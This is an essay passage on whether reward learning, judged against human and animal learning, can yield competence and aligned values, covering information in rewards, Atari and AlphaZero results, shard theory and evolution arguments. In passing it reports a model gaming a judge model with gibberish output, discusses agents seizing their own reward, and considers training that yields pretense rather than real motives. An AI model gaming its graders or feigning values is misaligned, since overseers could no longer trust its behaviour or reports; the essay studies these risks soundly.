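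The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more detailed version of this argument in his 2019 article *A critique of pure learning*. He argued that animals are born with brain circuits that let them learn very quickly, and that most of their behaviour doesn't come from clever learning rules. The article also explains why genes can't store a finished brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or about 10¹⁴ in total. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need roughly 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, worth 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits in total. That is about 600,000 times too small, even if every letter were about the brain. Genes must therefore hold compact rules for growing circuits, such as which kinds of cell connect to which.

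People draw opposite conclusions from this bottleneck. Patel told Karpathy that evolution seems closer to finding the learning algorithm than to supplying the knowledge. Zador thought that the rules for wiring the brain already contain a lot of useful structure. The zebra shows that some complicated abilities fit through the bottleneck, but not how many human ones do. Babies take about a year to walk and practice a lot in that time, so a study of walking would have to separate the effects of practice from those of growth.

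Some evidence suggests that learning doesn't require specific inherited skills. Javed gave Sequoia Capital the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and can no longer walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by looking at their feet. A separate programme for this is very unlikely to have evolved. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) makes a more formal case for learning. Its model learns actions in chains. A situation that reliably leads to food becomes rewarding in itself, and can then reinforce the action that led to it. The model reached optimal behaviour in a wide range of situations that animals face, though this doesn't show that animals acquire the behaviour the same way.

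Karpathy's claim about problem-solving is harder to assess because he supports it mostly with his own impression. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, but he also relies on his own experience, saying he predicts himself and others better when he assumes that people do use RL for intellectual tasks. He adds that people learn more intelligently than pure RL does, because they choose what to practise.

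An artificial agent could also inherit a starting point instead of beginning with random behaviour. Karpathy describes pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human text, as "our crappy evolution", meaning a practical substitute for the start that evolution gives animals. Sutton would prefer agents to learn from their own experience, but he told Patel that one digital agent could do this once and others could start as copies of it. Under Sutton's plan, though, the first agent would still have to learn without inherited circuits or elders to copy. Human children have both, so their success is poor evidence that this agent would succeed.

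### Could all of this be reinforcement learning after all?

Someone who thinks people learn largely by reinforcement could reply that the rewards in these examples are just hard to see. Infants may find it rewarding to make a sound that matches one they've heard, which would make babbling ordinary trial and error. Curiosity could work in a similar way. Sutton told Patel that the reward function should include a component for increasing understanding of the environment. For instance, if an infant's average prediction error for a stream of sounds falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the improvement of 0.2 could be the reward.

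A reward for better predictions would explain why a rat explores an empty maze, but not how it learns where a new corridor leads. To learn that, the rat has to compare what it expected with what it found. Saffran's infants didn't even have to explore, because the speech played whatever they did.

Patel defends a broader version in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he describes imitation learning as RL with a very short horizon, in which a language model guesses one word and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the true one. This blurs the useful distinction between learning that a guess was wrong and learning the right answer. Someone who guesses one word out of 50,000 and hears only that it was wrong still has 49,999 to choose from, while someone who also hears the right word has nothing left to find out. If both cases count as RL, then claiming that people learn by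 RL means little more than claiming that they learn. In the same essay, though, Patel writes that no machine-learning method perfectly describes human learning, and that passing on a culture is more like imitation than like RL from scratch.

Other researchers have made the reply testable. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, propose that seeing someone choose an option affects the observer much as a reward from that option would. If a demonstrator's choice adds to the stored value of an option, the observer should go on preferring that option after the demonstrator has left. If the choice only influences the observer's next decision, the preference should end once the demonstrator leaves.

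*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* proposes that people learn how much to rely on others in the same way they learn anything else. In its model, people treat others' choices or earnings as features of the situation and learn from experience whether these predict their own rewards. Someone who does badly after following the crowd should therefore follow it less next time. In six experiments with 1,941 people, the model explained social learning better than fixed rules such as "copy the majority" did, which is good evidence that reward shapes when adults copy. The model doesn't explain how people work out what someone else is doing, and it would need an extra assumption to explain why children copy a needless step that has never earned them anything.

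*Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* describes how modellers express learning by observation in RL terms, using two kinds of prediction error. One is the difference between what another person did and what the observer expected them to do. The other is the difference between the outcome that person got and the outcome the observer expected. Only the outcome error involves a reward, and the other person receives it. The action error may well drive learning, but an equation that resembles the one for TD learning isn't enough to make a process reinforcement learning.

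The claim that people maximise some reward becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders can add a new inborn reward whenever they need one. Every possible behaviour maximises some reward, because for any sequence of actions someone can write a reward function that gives 1 for exactly those actions and 0 for all others. Defenders could explain a child who copies a needless step by a reward for copying, and a child who skips it by a reward for saving effort.

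To make a testable claim, a researcher has to specify the reward before seeing the behaviour it is meant to explain, and then use it to predict something else. If infants babble because matching sounds is rewarding, they should also work to hear matching sounds in other ways, such as by pressing a button, and they should babble differently if they can't hear themselves. If neither happened, that would be evidence against the proposed reward. Anyone who then proposed another reward to save the theory would have to test that one too.

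Even if this reply is correct, it weakens the argument from human learning. If people copy and explore because of inborn rewards, then the human reward function contains much more than food, warmth and comfort. An artificial agent with the same learning rule but rewarded only for points or profit would have no reason to copy a procedure before the procedure had earned it a reward.

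## Can slow, error-prone learning produce competence and sound judgement?

An agent with no one to copy has to rely heavily on its rewards, and a reward contains very little information. Alan Turing pointed this out in 1950, when he proposed building a machine with a child's mind and then educating it. He wrote that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the total number of them. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing taught a simple machine a few things this way, but he didn't consider the experiment much of a success. He thought a learning machine would also need "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving it orders.

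Karpathy made a similar complaint about language models in his 2025 interview with Patel. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would review the solution and work out which parts went well.

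### How much information is in a reward?

Information theory makes the objection exact. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 0.5, this comes to 1 bit. When $p$ is 0.01, a success gives 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each of the other 99 gives about 0.014 bits, since the learner expected to fail. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

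A learner who hears the right answer gets $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that answer. This amount grows as the learner gets worse:

| Chance of getting it right | Bits from hearing "right" or "wrong" | Bits from hearing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the same formula to show that pass-or-fail rewards are most informative when a model succeeds half the time. So frequent mistakes don't by themselves mean that trial and error is going badly. A learner that never failed would get no information from its results. The lack of information is worst for beginners, who fail almost every time and learn almost nothing from each failure.

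Reinforcement learning compares worse with pretraining as tasks get longer. In pretraining, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of human text and then sees the real one. Toby Ord estimates in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. At 3 bits each, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt at a problem, graded only pass or fail, provides at most one bit.

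RL works well for language models, although from these numbers one would expect it to fail. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining. It suggests that the few bits in a reward are all about success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that RL copes better than training on worked examples when training can change only a handful of the model's internal numbers, because worked examples force a model to absorb many details that don't affect whether the answer is right.

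If that is correct, whether reward is enough depends on how much the learner still has to learn. A concert pianist may need only one bit from the conductor, faster or slower, to play a passage as the conductor wants, while a beginner could get that bit a thousand times and still not be able to play it. The information argument is therefore strong against learning from nothing by reward alone, but much weaker against learning by reward once the learner knows a lot, which is how adults nearly always learn.

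### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts only the information in the reward, but a learner usually observes much more. Suppose a cook serves a soup and the guests don't eat it. Their reaction gives the cook at most one bit of information. But the cook can also taste the soup, notice that it's too salty and remember adding salt twice. The cook can then identify the mistake and use knowledge of what salt does to work out a fix. An RL agent that learns a model of the world can use observations in the same way. Turing stated his limit only for a pupil with no source of information besides the reward, so it doesn't apply to such an agent.

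Value estimates also help, as they let Sutton's chess player learn before the game ends. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same point about language models to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). A model that gives up on one approach to a maths problem after a thousand steps could immediately learn not to choose that approach in similar situations. Sutskever expected value functions to make RL more efficient, but he thought an agent could do everything without them that it could do with them, "just more slowly".

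He suggested that emotions help people judge early whether a plan is going well. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. The story resembles that of Elliot, a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in the 1990s. Elliot's intelligence scores stayed normal after an operation for a brain tumour, but his finances and marriage collapsed. Such cases fit this idea but don't prove it, since damage to the frontal lobes can also disrupt planning and self-control.

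Sutskever used the same idea to explain how teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. A learner knows straight away when a turn went badly, without anyone scoring it. He thinks evolution built in some of this sense, and that it works in so many situations because emotions are fairly simple. He gave hunger as a possible exception, because it guides people badly where food is plentiful.

But all the information in value estimates about what is rewarding comes from earlier rewards or from evolution. An entrepreneur who updates her expectations every week for ten years has about 520 prediction errors to learn from instead of one final result. Yet if she wrongly believes that press coverage leads to profit, every flattering article will strengthen the wrong habits.

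Developers have found it hard to give language models reliable feedback on intermediate steps. Karpathy told Patel about an attempt to use a second model as the judge. The student model's scores suddenly became perfect because it was writing solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated very highly. He still expected methods in which a model reviews its own work to help. *SRPO* (2026) describes one such method, in which a model reflects on its attempt and gets feedback on every token. The paper reports that methods of this general kind match ordinary RL with 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. Karpathy's complaint is therefore about a particular way of doing RL, which researchers are already changing.

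### People and machines learning the same games

Video games offer the most direct comparison of sample efficiency, because people and agents can play the same ones. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind reported that an agent called DQN had learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the two hours or so that a professional tester had practised. DQN still did much worse than the tester on many games. Davidson (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the gap between people and such agents as a sign that they learn different kinds of knowledge with different algorithms.

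Later agents closed much of this gap. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, it reached a median of 109% after two hours of play. Its mean was 194%, because it did extremely well on a few games. RL agents therefore no longer need weeks of play to match a person at Atari. However, EfficientZero had to learn each game separately, and people usually need much less than two hours to learn how a game works.

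*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes an agent that learned about as fast as people on 90 Atari-style games, taking minutes per game. Its designers had given it an intuitive theory like people's, in which physical objects and agents with intentions affect one another. The agent used rewards and experience to work out which version of the theory fitted each game.

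People seem to rely on similar knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and fetches a key to open a door. They gave no instructions. They then changed the game's appearance to remove clues about what things were, while leaving the rules and the shortest route alone. A different group of 120 people played each version:

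| What the players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
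| All of these clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

The most useful knowledge was very general. Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than knowing what a key is for. In the last version, people moved around almost at random and many gave up, so Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep them playing.

They also tested an RL agent on a simpler game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 without the familiar pictures. The agent needed about 4 million either way, because it had no prior knowledge of what the pictures represented. Even without the pictures, people needed about 600 times fewer key presses than the agent. Some of that remaining advantage must also come from knowledge, because the players still understood gravity, arrow keys and the general idea of a video game. The experiment can't show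 how much comes from knowledge and how much from a better learning algorithm.

Sutskever thinks there must be a better algorithm. He told Patel that evolution might explain why people see and move well, but that it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which they still learn more efficiently than models do. The argument is reasonable, though Dubey and colleagues found that very general assumptions matter most, and some of those might also help with programming. Sutskever also mentioned that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case hardware would explain part of the difference.

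The gap in language is even larger. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person meets about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He considers whether larger models could make up the difference, using a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a model's error from its size $N$ and its amount of training data $D$:

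$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When developers split their computing budget optimally between model size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times its previous value without raising the total error. That would reduce the data it needs by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than a gap of 50,000 or more. The formula describes only networks trained with current methods, so a different method might do better.

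He also points out that low sample efficiency may not matter commercially, because a company can pay once for a huge amount of practice and then use the trained model in billions of conversations. This is an important concession to those who think reward-trained agents can become capable. A slow learner can still become very good at any task for which enough practice is affordable, and the severity of its mistakes then matters more than their number.

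### Slow learning that produces a fast learner

Slow learning can also teach an agent to learn quickly. The psychologist Harry Harlow showed something like this in monkeys in the 1940s. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, with food always under the same one. After several trials, Harlow introduced a new pair. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs, they chose at random on the first trial and almost always chose correctly from the second trial on.

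A simple model-free learner wouldn't improve like this. Its values for old objects don't apply to new ones, so it would learn the thousandth pair as slowly as the first. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 5 in the softmax rule, one rewarded choice gives the right object a value of 0.1 and a 62% chance of being chosen next.

In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an explanation in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They trained recurrent neural networks, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next and so works as a memory. Meta-reinforcement learning has two levels:

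1. The network plays many short tasks of the same kind. At each moment it receives its last action and last reward as inputs.
2. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that it earns more reward across all the tasks. This is the outer learner.
3. The researchers then freeze the connections and give the network a new task. It still improves during the task, because its changing activity keeps track of what has worked. This is the inner learner.

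On a version of Harlow's task, the network learned to pick the right object from the second trial on. The inner learner can also differ in type from the outer one. Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a network on the two-step task, and the network came to choose as a model-based learner would. In other simulations, the network learned faster when rewards changed often, much as people's learning rates vary by task.

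"Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system" suggests that dopamine drives slow training in the brain, while activity in the prefrontal cortex does the fast learning. The paper's simulations reproduced a range of findings from people and animals, which makes the idea plausible, but other explanations could fit the same findings. If the idea is right, years of clumsy learning in childhood could produce an adult who learns a new card game in five minutes. The fast learning would still depend on past experience. If a network has only seen food stay under the same object, nothing in its training has taught it to check whether the food has moved.

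Even if people do have a slow outer learner that trains a fast one, the outer learner doesn't have to use rewards. A language model can pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its connections. As Patel pointed out to Karpathy, it acquires this ability in pretraining, which teaches it only to predict text.

### Does reward add abilities to a language model?

Language models that can reason through a problem have usually been through both pretraining and RL, so we can't tell from their test scores alone what RL contributed. Researchers try to separate the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counting the problems it solves at least once. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

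Suppose a model solves a certain problem 2% of the time before RL and 60% of the time afterwards. The original model could already produce the solution, since in 100 attempts it would have an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). RL has made a rare success common, which is useful but can look like a new ability when the model is tested on a single attempt.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that much of the RL training at the time had made models more reliable at problems they could already solve, without adding new abilities. RL-trained models beat their originals on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the originals solved more problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that when models could use external tools, RL improved both the average score and the share of problems solved at least once, which conventional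 RL had failed to do. This is some evidence that reward can add abilities when the agent gets new information by acting. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison allowed only 32 attempts, and a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has about a 3% chance of solving it in 32.

An agent that starts from human text can't show whether trial and error is enough by itself, because the text includes explanations, proofs and descriptions of people correcting their mistakes, all of which somebody else worked out. Karpathy told Patel about an early project at OpenAI to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Their trial and error almost never earned a reward, so they couldn't learn. People now train such agents successfully by starting with a language model. That success supports the claim that reward can improve an agent that already knows a lot, but it neither supports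 nor refutes Sutton's hope for agents that learn from their own experience.

The best evidence for pure trial and error comes from board games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random moves, saw no human games and became better at chess than the strongest existing program. Because it played against itself, its opponent was always about as good as it was, and each result gave it close to one full bit of information. But it needed about 44 million games, which would take a person playing eight one-hour games a day 15,000 years. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of chess built in, so it could calculate where any sequence of moves would lead.

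AlphaZero shows that an agent can become extremely capable through reward without copying anyone. But it learned by playing games, where the rules never change, a clear result comes within a few hundred moves, and the loser can start again. Most situations in which people need good judgement are very different.

### When does practice produce good judgement?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often right. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to find out why they disagreed, and ended up mostly agreeing. The paper argues that people develop reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the person needs a long time to learn those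 regularities, with prompt and clear feedback.

Chess players meet both conditions, and experienced firefighters meet them to a lesser extent. People who pick individual shares don't, because prices are too unpredictable for anyone to learn reliable cues from them. Kahneman later compared anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who often never find out whether they missed something. Anaesthetists therefore have a much better chance of learning from experience.

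When these conditions are not met, people still gain confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped to assess candidates for officer training by watching them get a log over a wall. He and his colleagues felt sure they could see who would make a good leader. Reports from the training school showed that their predictions were barely better than guesses, but they kept making predictions and feeling sure of them.

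Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor with a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. He got the results he expected, so there was no prediction error to correct him.

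Their conditions apply to artificial agents for the same reason. An RL agent's value estimates become accurate where the same situations keep leading to similar rewards and the agent visits them often. Elsewhere, its estimates may be inaccurate, but it acts on them in the same way. This helps explain why training with reward has worked best for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result within minutes.

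Even real experts are often good at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who judge ordinary accounts well but are much worse at judging signs of fraud. Sutskever gave Patel a similar example of two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said the models of late 2025 resembled the first student, because developers trained them on every competition problem they could find.

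### Rare, delayed and irreversible mistakes

Trial and error is particularly bad at teaching people to avoid rare disasters. Suppose a worker saves one minute each time they skip a safety check, but one skip in a thousand causes an accident that loses 5,000 minutes. Accidents then lose five minutes per skip on average, so each skip has a net loss of four minutes. But the worker has a 61% chance of skipping the check 500 times without an accident ($0.999^{500}$). After 500 such skips, a learner that updates its values from these rewards would value skipping the check at almost exactly +1 minute.

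When the accident happens, the same learner overreacts. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate falls from +1 to −499 in one step, when the true average is −4. It then stops skipping the check and never finds out that the estimate is wrong. That does no harm here, but if the accident had wasted only 500 minutes, skipping the check would have saved time on average, and the learner would still have given up skipping for good. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a thousand, a person needs about 3,000 tries without an accident, which is more than most people get with any dangerous decision.

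Delay causes a different problem, as it does for the families who cook bitter manioc. A learner with accurate value estimates could notice the harm sooner, but it can form those estimates only after connecting the illness with the cooking. A learner also can't learn from a mistake that kills it.

People become competent in dangerous jobs largely by avoiding trial and error. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators and study reports of accidents that killed other pilots. Surgeons spend years assisting before they operate alone. So the human examples that would be most reassuring about an agent's judgement are also the ones in which people learned least from reward.

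Artificial agents could use the same methods, and they have some advantages. A simulator can expose an agent to ten thousand engine failures in a day, though the agent will also learn the simulator's inaccuracies. Copies of an agent can also share what they learn. If a thousand copies each skip the safety check a hundred times, they will have about a hundred accidents between them, enough to estimate the risk well. But somebody has to suffer those accidents, and sharing doesn't help with a mistake too serious to be allowed to happen even once.

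Sound judgement also includes knowing when not to act, and whether an agent learns this depends heavily on the reward function. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and also 0 for saying that it doesn't know. It will learn to guess every time, because guessing never costs anything. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, answering pays only when

$$p - 3(1-p) > 0$$

which means when the agent is more than 75% likely to be right. A designer can therefore reward caution. But the agent also has to know how likely it is to be right, and it can only check its confidence against results on the kinds of question it has already met. An agent that is wrongly 90% sure in an unfamiliar situation will go ahead, even though its reward function was designed to make it careful.

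## Does the way people acquire values show that reward-trained agents can be aligned?

Turner and Pope argued in 2022 that the way people come to have values is the best available evidence about alignment. They start from the fact that some people care about others, including others who can do nothing for them in return. Something that happened in those people's brains during their lifetimes must have produced the caring. Researchers can therefore be sure that there is an answer to how a person came to care, but not that there is a way to make a machine care.

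They thought the field had mostly neglected this question. Many researchers regarded human kindness as a jumble of evolutionary accidents, or explained it by noting that evolution favoured it. Neither view explains how a particular child becomes kind, which is what an engineer would want to know. Pope pointed out that the Wright brothers learned from birds without having to repeat their evolution.

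In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope added that copying the process by which people form values is safer than copying a description of those values. Suppose someone wants a replica of an old painting but doesn't know what matters about it. A photograph reproduces only what the camera records. A painter would get the picture slightly wrong, but would also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint without having to list either. Nobody has a full list of human values, so Pope would rather have an AI form its values the way people do. This works only if researchers get the process right, since a painter who used watercolours would also lose the texture.

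### How a smile becomes a motive

Shard theory is Turner and Pope's account of how people acquire values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, uses a friend's smile as an example. Suppose six-year-old Nora tells a joke and her classmate Tom smiles.

1. The smile triggers a reward in Nora's brain. Inborn circuits supply it by detecting something simple, such as the look of a smiling face. They have no way to detect friendship.
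2. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward, such as her decision to sit beside Tom and her idea for the joke.
3. Those thoughts and actions become more likely in similar situations. Tom's arrival now makes Nora want to joke, while her dentist's does not.
4. Simple responses link up into longer ones. Sitting beside Tom has become attractive, so the next reward also strengthens whatever got her the seat, such as arriving early.
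5. As Nora learns more about the world, these linked responses start to influence her plans. She phones Tom when he is ill, although she can't see him smile.

Turner and Pope call the result a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *Shard Theory* describes typical shards as chains of many smaller ones. In its example, a baby's crying happens to bring a bright red disk within reach, which strengthens both the crying and the reaching. An adult has many shards, and her behaviour depends on which ones her situation activates.

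The theory does rule some things out. Turner mentions the experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat. Doctors and teachers have usually rewarded deference, so the theory predicts obedience in those experiments. Evidence that people become unusually obedient around chihuahuas would count against it.

By the fifth step, most of us would say that Nora cares about Tom. If the story is right, a crude reward for smiling faces has produced a motive that concerns a person. Optimists hope that a designer's crude rewards could produce similar motives in an artificial agent.

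### Reward as the cause of a motive

Many people assume that an agent trained by reward will want reward. Turner thinks this confuses what shapes an agent with what the agent is after, and the mathematics of one common family of RL methods, called policy gradients, supports him. After each action, the method changes the agent by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})$$

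$\theta$ (theta) stands for the strengths of the agent's connections, $\pi$ (pi) is its policy, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The last term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. Suppose Nora is equally likely to sit with Tom or alone, a smile is worth 1, and the learning rate is 1. One smile raises her chance of sitting with Tom from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 82%. The reward determines how much she changes, but when she next chooses a seat, she uses only $\theta$ and what she sees, and the rule doesn't require her to predict or want the reward.

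Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Nora would be one if she would give up Tom for a pill that produced the same reward as his smile. Turner gives several reasons to doubt that training normally leads there:

- Credit assignment can strengthen only the thoughts that an agent actually has. Nora was thinking about Tom, not about her reward circuits.
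- Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If Tom always sits by the window, it favours a child who seeks windows as much as one who seeks reward.
- By the time Nora can understand what the pill does, she already cares about Tom and can foresee that she would neglect him if she took it.
- The theorems which prove that RL agents end up maximising reward assume that they try every option many times. In the real world, an agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

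One objection is that these points fit model-free agents best. A model-based agent may choose the plan with the highest expected reward, in which case reward is part of how it decides. *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. People also plan, and the equation above doesn't show whether Nora's plans aim at Tom's happiness or her own pleasure. Turner concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

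In 2025 Turner also withdrew an argument that assumed an artificial agent would have no concept of reward early in training, just as children grow fond of their friends long before they hear about reward systems. A language model is trained on text about reward before its RL training begins, so it may already produce reasoning about reward that RL can strengthen.

Even if Turner is right, the agent may not want what its designer intended. Nora might discover that Tom smiles most when she mocks an unpopular classmate. She would then acquire a motive to mock, and like her fondness for Tom, that motive would not be a desire for reward. Turner's claim removes only one reason to expect disaster, the idea that a trained agent must try to seize control of its own reward.

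### Evolution or a single lifetime?

Pessimists point instead to human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls natural selection one of their favourite points of reference. Evolution selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but it produced people who like sex and use contraceptives to have it without having children. If such strong selection for one result created minds that want something else, training for reward might do so too. The difference might not show until the agents were clever enough to get what they wanted without producing the result they were trained for, as people did by inventing contraception.

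Pope replies that this compares the wrong processes. Evolution never adjusted anyone's goals directly:

| | Evolution | A human lifetime | Training an agent by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which set up the brain and its reward function | Connections in one brain | Connections in one network |
| What drives the change | Differences in the number of surviving offspring | Rewards and prediction errors | Rewards, and prediction errors in pretraining |
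| What happens to an individual's learning | Nearly all of it dies with the individual | It accumulates | It accumulates |

On this view, once we know Nora's brain, her reward function and her upbringing, we can't learn anything more about what she wants from her ancestors' history. In 2022 Pope gave rough weights to the evidence about how training relates to an agent's eventual goals. He put about 66% on human lifetimes, 4% on evolution and 30% on everything else, including results from machine learning, though he said he hadn't considered the numbers very deeply. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) added that a generation of animals goes through billions of learning steps and loses the results when it dies, while evolution only slightly changes the mix of traits.

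Carlsmith also points out that evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of genes. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are from human text early in their development, so training could make them want to be honest and helpful, though an agent can understand honesty without being honest.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans. It counts human intelligence as an enormous success by evolution's measure, since it made our species far more numerous instead of driving it extinct. This is true so far, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in more than half of the world's countries. And even if an agent had behaved as intended for millennia, its designer would have little reassurance if it had never had the intended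 goal.

Pope seems right that a lifetime is a better guide than evolution to what one reward function does to one learner. But someone has to find the reward function. Nora inherited hers from ancestors who had survived and raised children. Developers try one reward function, look at how the agent behaves and try another, and this search resembles evolution more than childhood.

When a critic made this objection, Pope answered that the search can't require much precision. People who are blind from birth lack every reward that depends on sight, and their brains use the visual areas for other things, yet they grow up with ordinary human values. A blind Nora would never see Tom smile but could still become his friend. This is good evidence that values don't depend on every detail of the reward function. But blindness leaves other social rewards in place, because a blind child still hears laughter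 and feels hugs. People with weak inborn social drives, which may include people with psychopathy, provide a harder test.

### Training that never stops

People also keep learning from reward throughout their lives. If Nora cheats Tom when she is thirty, he stops smiling, their friends hear about it, and she may lose her job. Pope told AXRP that human reward circuits supervise our thinking all our lives, and he saw a similarity in AI research, where researchers had begun to mix human preferences into pretraining. But this lifelong supervision also makes the human evidence harder to interpret. Some of an adult's decency may be a settled motive, and some may be a response to surroundings that keep rewarding it. We can't tell how much of each there is by watching people in those surroundings.

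History suggests that people's surroundings strongly affect how they behave. In *Ordinary Men*, the historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, and most had presumably treated their neighbours decently. In 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of a Polish village, and offered to excuse those who didn't feel up to it. Browning estimated that only 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it or dropped out.

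Social pressure, however, can change how people behave without changing what they want. A gay teenager in a hostile town may pretend to be straight for years and then leave as soon as he can. Most of us are glad that the pressure didn't change his desires, but a developer would find the same result worrying in an agent, since it means that years of consistent rewards can produce a convincing pretense instead of a new motive.

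Voudouris and colleagues observe that the norms and institutions which constrain people do not yet constrain AI systems. A developer could freeze an agent's connections after training so that bad influences don't corrupt it, but then the agent couldn't learn from people's disappointment either.

### Does the brain assign credit as the theory assumes?

Shard theory requires reward to strengthen thoughts as well as movements, and some experiments support this. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys food when a chosen neuron in their motor cortex fired faster, and the monkeys learned to make it do so. In 2011 Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues paid volunteers according to how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for stripes at a certain angle. The volunteers learned to produce the pattern, and became better at recognising those stripes, without knowing what earned them the money.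 Reward can therefore strengthen brain activity that produces no movement, although a pattern for stripes is much simpler than the thought that Tom might be lonely.

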